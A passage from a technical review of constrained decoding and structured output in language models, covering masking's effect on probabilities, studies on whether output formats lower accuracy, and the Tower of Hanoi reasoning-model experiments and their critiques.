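A more powerful automaton would not solve this in general. To compare two pieces of free text, a machine has to read back the first in its original order while it reads the second. A stack returns the letters in reverse, so a pushdown automaton cannot do this. If the schema allowed only a short list of nationalities, the automaton could enforce the rule by having a separate state for each one. Even then, it would only make the record consistent, so if the model had wrongly written "Italian" for Ashby, the mask would force `true`.

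The Tower of Hanoi has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Whether disk 3 may land on peg 1 depends on every move before it, and an ordinary JSON schema cannot express that dependence.

### How masking changes the probabilities

A mask allows a token if at least one valid ending is still possible after it. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending, which can distort the choice between valid outputs.

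Suppose a format has only two valid strings, "ab" and "cd". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "c" with probability 0.4. After "a" it writes "b" with probability 0.1, and after "c" it writes "d" with probability 0.9.

| Output | Model alone | With a mask at each step | Model alone, counting only valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 |
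| cd | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86 |
| Anything else | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step both letters can lead to a valid string, so the mask changes nothing. If the engine picks "a", the only allowed continuation is "b", and renormalization raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. This discards the low probability of "b", which was the model's evidence against "ab". An engine that always takes the most probable token does even worse, because it writes "ab" every time although the model gives "cd" six times the probability.

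Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Grammar-aligned decoding aims to produce only valid strings while preserving the model's relative probabilities for them, as in the last column of the table. Rejection sampling is a simple way to do this. The model writes freely, and invalid outputs are discarded until one is valid. In the example, 42% of attempts are valid, so it takes 2.4 attempts on average. With a long output and a strict format, nearly every attempt may fail.

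To get the right probabilities in a single pass, the engine would have to multiply each token's probability by its expected future grammaticality. This is Park and colleagues' term for the chance that the model, generating without constraints after that token, would end with a valid string. It is 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "c", so the products are 0.06 and 0.36, which renormalize to 0.14 and 0.86. Ordinary masking in effect sets expected future grammaticality to 1 for both tokens. For a real model, nobody can compute the exact value in general, because it is a sum over every possible continuation.

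Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns these figures from its own samples. It starts like ordinary masking, with a value of 1 for both "a" and "c". Suppose the first sample is "ab". While generating it, the algorithm finds that only 0.1 of the probability after "a" is valid, so it lowers the value for "a" to 0.1. The probability that the next sample starts with "a" is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. Once the algorithm has also sampled "cd", it lowers the value for "c" to 0.9, and the probabilities are exact. For real grammars, Park and colleagues prove that the probabilities become exact in the limit of infinitely many samples.

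The distortion can be large. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral 8x7B to write a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the mask forced the model to write 00000 whenever it began with 0.

ASAp is a less convincing remedy than the example suggests. The team drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral 7B. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, masking gave a correct program 363 times and ASAp 69 times. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems, and on some problems ASAp had barely moved towards the right probabilities after all 2,000 samples.

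Production systems still use the simpler method. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion persists in a common speed-up, in which a fast process drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Another approach trains the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points over masking and then choosing the most probable token, across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation.

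For ordinary data extraction, the distortion is probably small. If a model already puts almost all its probability on allowed tokens, Z stays close to 1 at every step and the mask changes almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with the prompt and any prior reasoning held fixed, masking never makes a correct and valid answer less likely than it was without the mask. In the example, "cd" rises from 0.36 to 0.4, still far short of 0.86. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss it measured with output formats to the prompt rather than the mask.

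### Outputs that run out of room

A mask keeps a valid ending possible, but it does not make the model reach that ending before the token limit. Asadulaev tested six flat schemas with a range of limits, each large enough for some valid record. With ordinary masking, 3 of 90 outputs were valid. When the engine also calculated the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state and blocked any token that would leave too little room, all 90 were valid.

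An engine that shortens records to fit a token limit can keep them valid but lose content. One record described a conference, listed three attendees and took 75 tokens in full. With a limit of 48 tokens, it listed only one attendee, whose name was "Dr.". With a limit of 32, the venue, city and attendee list were all empty. All these records pass the validator, so a shortened one can go straight into a database, whereas a broken one would at least alert the program to an error. Such an engine therefore needs to report to the program when the limit affected the output.

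Recursive schemas add another risk, because a record can keep getting deeper without breaking a rule. In October 2026, Asadulaev gave Qwen3.5-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, five tasks with recursive schemas, each phrased in three ways. The outputs included a directory tree, a threaded discussion and an expression tree, which represents a formula as nested operations. Asadulaev ran two engines, llguidance and a new one, in two modes each, with a limit of 400 tokens.

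All of them failed on the expression task. The model kept opening new sub-expressions until it reached the token limit with llguidance or the maximum depth of 64 with the new engine. In three of the four modes, the other 12 outputs were all valid.

Erickson's condition that a recursion's reductions must end in a base case explains the failure. The schema has a base case, a plain number, but never requires the model to use it. The mask allows another sub-expression at every level because the brackets could still close later. As in the two-string example, the mask treats an ending that the model will almost never write the same as one it is certain to write.

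The test covers one small model that always took its most probable token, so we can't infer much from it about how often larger models would produce runaway expressions. But an unlimited recursive schema does nothing to prevent them. A depth limit in the schema would, and Asadulaev's rule for saving room might too. On the other four recursive tasks, that rule raised the number of valid outputs from 2 to 54 out of 61. It could close the brackets of a runaway expression, but the formula could still be wrong.

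### Models that only choose

A developer can avoid most of these problems by asking the model only to choose from a list of options. Jev, released in September 2026, takes a question and a list of options and returns one of them. It writes no free text, so there is nothing to parse, cut off or nest. *Jev means structured output is interesting again* (Goedecke, 2026) reports response times between 70 and 500 milliseconds, fast enough to play Doom from a text description of the screen.

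Jev's developers call it immune to hallucination. Goedecke considers this a play on words, because a model choosing between blue, red and yellow can still answer that the sky is red. He also argues that an ordinary language model can do much the same as Jev. A programmer writes the record up to the choice, then has the model generate a single token, with everything except the permitted options masked. If each option is one token, the distortion in the two-string example also disappears, because no later token can make the chosen option less likely.

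But a model that answers in a single step cannot write a chain of thought first. Goedecke expects this to limit such models to about the performance of language models that don't reason.

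## Does asking for a format make a model's answers worse?

Most formats, unlike a list of options, leave room for a chain of thought. A JSON record, for example, can include a text field where the model writes its reasoning before its answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether such formats still lower accuracy and, if so, whether the cause is the request in the prompt or the mask.

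### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in prose and in formats such as JSON, and some also ran in JSON mode. The structured output had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on Last Letter, where the model has to join the last letters of four names.

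| Model | GSM8K: prose | JSON on request | JSON mode | Last Letter: prose | JSON on request | JSON mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

The order of the fields explains at least part of the collapse on Last Letter. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer.

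Parse failures explain some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON with the two named fields, but 60% of its records did not parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parse failures are not the main cause, which is right for GPT-3.5 but looks wrong for Claude. GPT-3.5 lost 27 points although nearly all its records parsed. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7%, about the same as in prose.

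On classification tasks, asking for a format often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right disease from 49 options in 41.6% of cases when it answered in prose and 84.9% when it used JSON mode.

### The objection that the prompts differed

In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt (also written dottxt), a company that sells constrained-decoding software. He found in the published data that the prompts for prose and for JSON mode were not equivalent. The prose prompt specified the layout of the answer, while one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama 3 8B read only "You must use the tool", without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields.

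Kurt then wrote a JSON prompt with a worked example and ran Llama 3 8B on Last Letter with and without a mask. It scored 77% with the mask and 73% without. On GSM8K, it scored 78% with structured output and 77% without. These differences are small, and the four points on Last Letter amount to six of its 150 questions. His mask also allowed only answers of exactly four capital letters, which gives the model information about the answer as well as its format.

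The prose scores also depended on a second language model, which Tam and colleagues used to find the answer in each reply and which a real program might not have. Kurt found that 57% of one set of Llama's recorded prose replies counted as correct when the second model extracted the answers, compared with 35% when a simple pattern based on the requested wording was used.

Kurt's rerun shows that the worst JSON-mode results came from bad prompts. But he mostly compared the same prompt with and without a mask, while Tam and colleagues compared a request for prose with a request for a format. So even if the mask is harmless, asking for a format could still reduce accuracy.

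### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that one kind of format limits what a model can compute. For example, suppose a model is given a map of one-way streets and asked whether a driver can get from *s* to *t*. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token, so it gets a single pass through its network.

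A network has a fixed number of layers, however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can compute no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit, a network of simple gates whose number of layers does not grow with the input. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, and complexity theorists widely believe that the street problem is outside it. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every map in one pass. The same argument applies to any format with a finite list of possible outputs, because the longest output on the list limits the number of passes.

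The limit disappears if the format lets the model write out its working before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any step-by-step procedure that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some model can write one step per token and then give the answer in the required format. The proof constructs a special model for each procedure, so it doesn't show that a trained model will do this well.

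The theorem doesn't apply to a record with an unlimited text field for reasoning, because such a format allows infinitely many outputs. An unmasked model that answers immediately has the same limit, so the mask itself doesn't cause it.

Their experiments fit this reading. They gave nine open models word problems with letters in place of numbers, so that each answer is a formula. With a mask from the first token, the models scored between one point lower and five points higher than with neither a mask nor a chain of thought. Their own method, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between the markers `<<` and `>>`. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with a mask throughout, 29% with an unmasked chain of thought, and 38% with CRANE. With the unmasked chain of thought, 18% of its formulas were malformed.

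### Separating the request from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee et al., April 2026) measured the two possible causes separately. It compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format, then kept that prompt and added a mask. Lee and colleagues tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The record again had fields for reasoning and answer, and they switched off the models' hidden reasoning.

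Across six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it without the mask.

The scoring method can exaggerate such losses. Lee and colleagues first extracted the mathematics answers with a fixed program, which missed many correct answers inside format markup. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

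They attribute the remaining loss to a change in how much the model writes when asked for a format. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits the usual explanation of why chain of thought helps.

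The newer closed models behaved differently. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks, with two of the open models for comparison.

| Model | Free answer | Change with the request | Change with request and mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
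| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Without a mask, the last three models lost almost nothing in any format and gained on the logic puzzles. But GPT-5.4 nano did very badly when a grammar enforced a format other than JSON. On mathematics, it lost 59 points with XML and 29 with LaTeX, but gained two with JSON. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working out the answer. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask, against 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output in JSON and that the skill did not transfer to other grammars.

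### Small models and long schemas

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 simple synthetic problems each. When the models were asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% of answers were right. When a mask allowed only an answer field, 100% of outputs fitted the schema, but 11.0% of answers were right. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but gave a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

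Most of that loss makes no difference to a program that reads the output, because many of the correct answers without the mask were in records the program would have rejected. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct hardly changed, from 12.0% without the mask to 11.0% with it. However, the mask turned errors that a parser would have caught into errors it can't catch.

Ray's second test is harder to explain away. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries fitted the schema with and without the mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

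The effect varied by model. SmolLM2, the largest of the three small models in the first test, did better with the mask because it was so bad at producing JSON without one.

Larger models can also lose accuracy if the format is demanding enough. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a schema with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, a solution with every step verified, and the answer. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its replies hit the token limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same analysis in prose, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

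Haiku 4.5 is also one of the models that lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their two-field record is much shorter than Fan's, which probably explains the difference. Running out of tokens can't fully explain every model's loss, though. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points with Fan's schema, and the loss remained when Fan quadrupled the token limit and no reply was cut off.

Fan also reports a loss for a much stronger model. On problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 128 correct answers out of 133 in free text and 121 in JSON. A gap of seven answers is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the format has no effect on top models when problems are near the limit of their ability.

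### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

The October 2026 proof by Nguyen and colleagues that a mask never makes a correct, valid answer less likely is short. Suppose a model has read a prompt *x* and written some reasoning *R*, and the correct answer *Y*\* consists of *T* tokens. A mask divides the probability of each of these tokens by its Z, the total for the allowed tokens at that step, so for the whole answer

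P_masked(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) = P(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*)

Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. It rises if, at any point in the correct answer, the mask blocks a token the model might have written.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and the mask applies only to the answer.
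- The mask allows the correct answer in the form that the scorer accepts.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.

In the two-string example from the previous section, suppose that "cd" is correct. Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0.9, so the mask raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.4, and the inequality holds. For the wrong answer "ab", Z₂ is 0.1, so its probability rises tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.6. Of the 0.58 that the model had given to invalid strings, 0.54 goes to the wrong answer and 0.04 to the right one.

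The second assumption can fail for trivial reasons. If a scorer accepts JSON inside a code fence but the mask forbids the fence, the mask blocks an answer that would have counted as correct.

No similar result holds if the mask also covers the reasoning, because it may then block good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that this can make answers better or worse. In one test, they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On AIME problems, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

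### Experiments with the same prompt

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, one of them only to extract answers. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names. For each output layout, they ran the same prompt with and without a mask. The masked version scored at least as well in every comparison on these tasks.

Some of the gains are large but are weak evidence of better reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's score on Last Letter in JSON rose from 23.1% to 86.7% when the mask enforced only the format. The scorer counted any record wrapped in code fences as a failure, so a program that deletes the fences might have recovered some of the same answers.

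When the model already followed the format, enforcing it barely changed the score, and the gains came from restricting the answer itself. Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose and then wrote its Last Letter answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a mask that enforced only the format, and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In some cases this requirement only removed the spaces from an answer such as "H E N E". In others it corrected a mistake, as when a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then written "oya".

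The layout affected accuracy even with the mask on. Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 65.2% when it reasoned in prose first. Its replies averaged 73 tokens with the JSON layout and 157 with prose first. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in this comparison, which scored 93.3% inside JSON and 95.7% with prose first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

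### How the results fit together

Tam and colleagues were right that asking for a format can lower accuracy, but, as Kurt argued, their test could not show that masking was the cause. Most of the evidence since then suggests that a format lowers accuracy when it removes the model's reasoning, shortens it or puts it after the answer. Models that reason just as well inside a record lose little accuracy, and on tasks that need no reasoning, accuracy may even improve.

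The small extra loss that Lee and colleagues found with a mask doesn't contradict the inequality, because their mask covered the reasoning field as well as the answer, and they counted correct answers even in malformed records. Ray's first test used the same scoring rule.

In the calendar test, a mask that blocks only invalid entries would have changed nothing if every unmasked entry was already valid and the prompt was the same. The engine may have blocked entries that the validator accepts, such as those with the fields in another order, or the prompts may have differed. The prompt template in Ray's appendix doesn't list the required field names, yet every unmasked entry had them, which suggests that the unmasked runs included further instructions. The fall to 48.0% is therefore a warning about a particular software set-up, and it can't show that masking itself makes a model choose wrong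 durations.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

If answers get worse because the model reasons and formats at the same time, doing one after the other should help. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024 with two calls, one to answer in prose and one to convert the answer to the required format. For most models, the scores matched those for prose answers.

Lee and colleagues found that two calls did significantly better than a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Switching on the model's hidden reasoning before a single reply helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Some two-call scores were higher than those of the free-text answers, so undoing the harm from the format can't explain the whole gain. The second call receives the question again along with the draft, so it may correct some mistakes. With Fan's long schema, Haiku 4.5 scored 82.0% when it reasoned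 first, 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted at once, and 89.0% in free text.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, January 2026) uses only one call. It lets the model write freely until a trigger token appears, and only then switches on the mask. In the October tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to a typical reply, whereas a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens.

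This is the most limited way to split a task. The same model still interprets the question, does all the reasoning and chooses the answer, and a program at most enforces the syntax at the end. A wrong calculation in the first step stays wrong in the finished record. Hybrid designs also give part of the calculation to a program.

Even this mild split adds a conversion step that can fail. In one set-up, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar and asked it to convert its own free answers to logic puzzles into that format. Without examples in the prompt, the converted answers were 36 points less accurate than the free ones, but with examples they were slightly more accurate.

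## What did the Tower of Hanoi experiments show?

The answers in the format tests were short, usually a number, a formula or a few letters. The solution to a tall Tower of Hanoi takes hundreds or thousands of moves, and one wrong move makes it invalid. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely at writing out these solutions once the puzzle passes a certain size. The team saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Critics replied that the test required an impossible or pointless amount of writing.

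### The experiment

The team used four puzzles. In each, the experimenter can raise the size while the rules stay the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg | 2^*n* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty cell. Checkers only move forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
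| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

Most of the tests compared a reasoning model with a counterpart that answers without a long chain of thought. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The team collected 25 answers per model and puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens for each reply. It analysed only replies in the requested format, so the scores reflect wrong moves rather than formatting errors. A solution could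 be correct even if it used more moves than necessary.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved five-disk towers almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers but almost none with nine.

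The number of moves required did not predict failure across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models rarely saw larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few worked examples of them.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which they began to fail, the chains became shorter again, although most replies were far below the token limit. The chains shortened most for o3-mini and less for Claude. This was one of two further findings that attracted most of the attention.

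The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the recursive procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The team had expected a clear improvement, because following a procedure should take much less work than finding one. It found the same pattern in Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence because the pseudocode in the paper's appendix tells the model to try every possible move and back out of dead ends, so the model still has to search.

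### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, argued that the tallest towers need more text than the models can produce. A move such as `[1, 0, 2]` takes about ten tokens, which gives these totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
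| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The token limit doesn't explain why models began to fail at seven or eight disks. The list of moves for those towers takes up about 4% of the 64,000-token limit or less. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimate that the chain of thought takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately hard puzzles, which still leaves plenty of room. They nevertheless attribute the failures to the limit, because it makes them inevitable at around 13 disks. The objection is right about 13-disk towers, whose moves don't fit within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks in a revised version.

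Lawsen concedes the gap and suggests that the models stop early on their own. In a replication posted on Twitter, some replies broke off with a remark that the pattern continues and the full list would be too long. Early stopping could explain some of the zero scores, and perhaps the shorter chains of thought too. But if it were the only problem, the moves listed would all be correct, and the simulator usually found a wrong one. The first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

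Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They repeated the single-reply test with up to eight disks and a 30,000-token limit, and saw the same collapse even though no reply reached the limit.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the previous moves had reached. Over ten trials per tower height, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. This set-up kept each reply short, but the model still had to make hundreds of correct moves in a row because a single mistake ruined the whole run.

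### Moving one disk at a time

A model that writes the whole list of moves in one reply also has to keep track of where every disk is. Su and colleagues removed that requirement by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, to a program that tracked the puzzle's state. Each model moved one disk per call and could see all its earlier moves. The program blocked illegal moves and sent back the new position.

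This made both models fail at a lower number of disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to a position they had already visited. At eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time.

Illegal moves and losing track of the position can't explain these failures, so the models must have been choosing bad legal moves. To choose a good move from the position alone, a player has to start from the largest disk that is out of place, work out where the next smaller one must wait, and continue down to a disk that can move. This takes up to *n* small inferences per move. The rule that moves the smallest disk every other turn avoids these inferences, but the models apparently did not apply it consistently. When a model writes the whole list of moves at once, it may instead be reproducing a familiar sequence from its training data, as Su and colleagues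 suggest.

The study is small, with only one test of each model per tower height, and it did not put reasoning models in the interactive set-up. However, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns to propose moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks, far earlier than the single model did. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

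### Was it bad luck in the sampling?

The software usually draws tokens at random, so a long list gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most probable token. R1 failed at eight disks, one fewer than with random picks. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with random picks.

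So random token sampling did not cause the collapse. The evidence is limited, because at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, so each tower height provides only about one independent answer. The result also doesn't rule out accumulated errors, since the most probable token can be wrong and a small chance of error at every move is enough to make the success rate fall steeply. If a model got 99.33% of its moves right, it would solve 18% of eight-disk towers but only 3% of nine-disk ones.

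*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) favours an explanation of this kind, based on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels. One observation by Shojaee and colleagues fits it badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. If the chance of error per move were constant, the number of disks should have little effect on where the first mistake occurs. But Khan and colleagues complain that Shojaee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how reliable such differences are.

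### River crossings that have no solution

Lawsen also found that the original River Crossing test marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. The test included puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three people, which can take at most five pairs across. A boat for two can take at most three pairs, and a boat for four can take any number.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in their revision and replied that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution exists. That answers the objection for those models, but it does not show that reasoning models in general cannot do the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it had little trouble with up to three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200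 crossings.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. With a four-seat boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, and each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. Repeating this takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases for Gemini had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. These cases have few valid solutions and no such simple pattern, so the model has to search for a solution.

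More pairs can make this puzzle easier, so a plot of accuracy against size can be misleading. The result also shows that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row if each step follows a simple enough rule. Gemini failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with solutions of about the same length.

### A list of moves or a program?

The most important objection for hybrid designs is about the output the test asked for. Lawsen instead asked several models to "output a Lua function that prints the solution when called" for 15 disks. Lua is a small programming language. The function can be as short as the pseudocode in the first section, while the list of moves it prints would take about five times the 64,000-token limit.

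Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with fewer than 5,000 tokens per reply. The comment gives no success rates, and Lawsen notes in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a solid statistical result. The finding is still easy to believe because the program is a standard classroom exercise.

Shojaee and colleagues don't dispute that models can write a program that solves the puzzle, but they say such programs are probably in the training data, so asking for one would test recall. They compare their ban on tools to a calculus exam where students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of what a model can do in its own text. The Lua test can't show that a model worked out the procedure on its own.

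But they then ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Lawsen's preliminary test counts against that worry in the simplest case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that could not list the moves for a moderately tall tower, could write a program that lists them for a much taller one.

River Crossing is a better test of whether models can write a program for a puzzle that requires some search. Khan and colleagues at Pfizer tried o4-mini with and without Python. Without Python, it failed on five pairs with a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could use Python, it solved the same five-pair puzzle by writing a breadth-first search, which checks every position one crossing away, then every position two crossings away, and so on. Five pairs and a boat can be arranged in at most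 2,048 ways, so the search finishes quickly.

The headline example in their comment, with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, is less informative about the value of tools because it belongs to the easy family that Gemini solved in plain text. It looks much harder, and its roughly two trillion arrangements are too many for a simple exhaustive search. The study also describes individual conversations without giving success rates.

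### Newer models

Stronger models have replaced all of those in the 2025 dispute, and tests from 2026 show both progress and remaining failures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles without tools. All six passed the first two difficulty levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 still performed well, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Pro failed.

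GPT-5 Pro was still the best model overall, with about 80% of its answers correct across all the puzzles. It and Gemini 3 Pro did well on River Crossing, and it lasted longest on Checker Jumping. So you can't infer much about how a model will do on a particular puzzle from a single overall ranking. The scoring distinguishes a wrong answer from a "collapse", in which the model gives no complete, readable answer within its budget. The paper describes most failures at the fourth Hanoi level as collapses, so some of them may be answers that stopped short rather than wrong moves.

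Blocks World looks easier for recent models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on related block-stacking tasks, often with the help of a chain of thought.

*BeyondBench*, by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), is the widest comparison of the effect of code, with 44 computational tasks that include the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, overall accuracy was 16.8% lower for GPT-5, 15.9% lower for GPT-5 mini and 44.0% lower for GPT-5 nano. The towers are short enough for the full list of moves to fit in the model's output, so the output limit can't explain the drop. But the figures combine all the tasks, most of them much simpler than the Tower of Hanoi, so they don't measure how much code helped on the puzzle itself.

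As of spring 2026, the best models could solve larger puzzles in plain text than the best models of 2025, but some leading models still failed at sizes that a short program handles easily. The exact sizes are weak evidence of what models in late 2026 can do.

### Finding a procedure and executing it

The Tower of Hanoi experiments suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure rather than knowing it. They could write the procedure as a program, and they still made mistakes when the prompt spelled it out.

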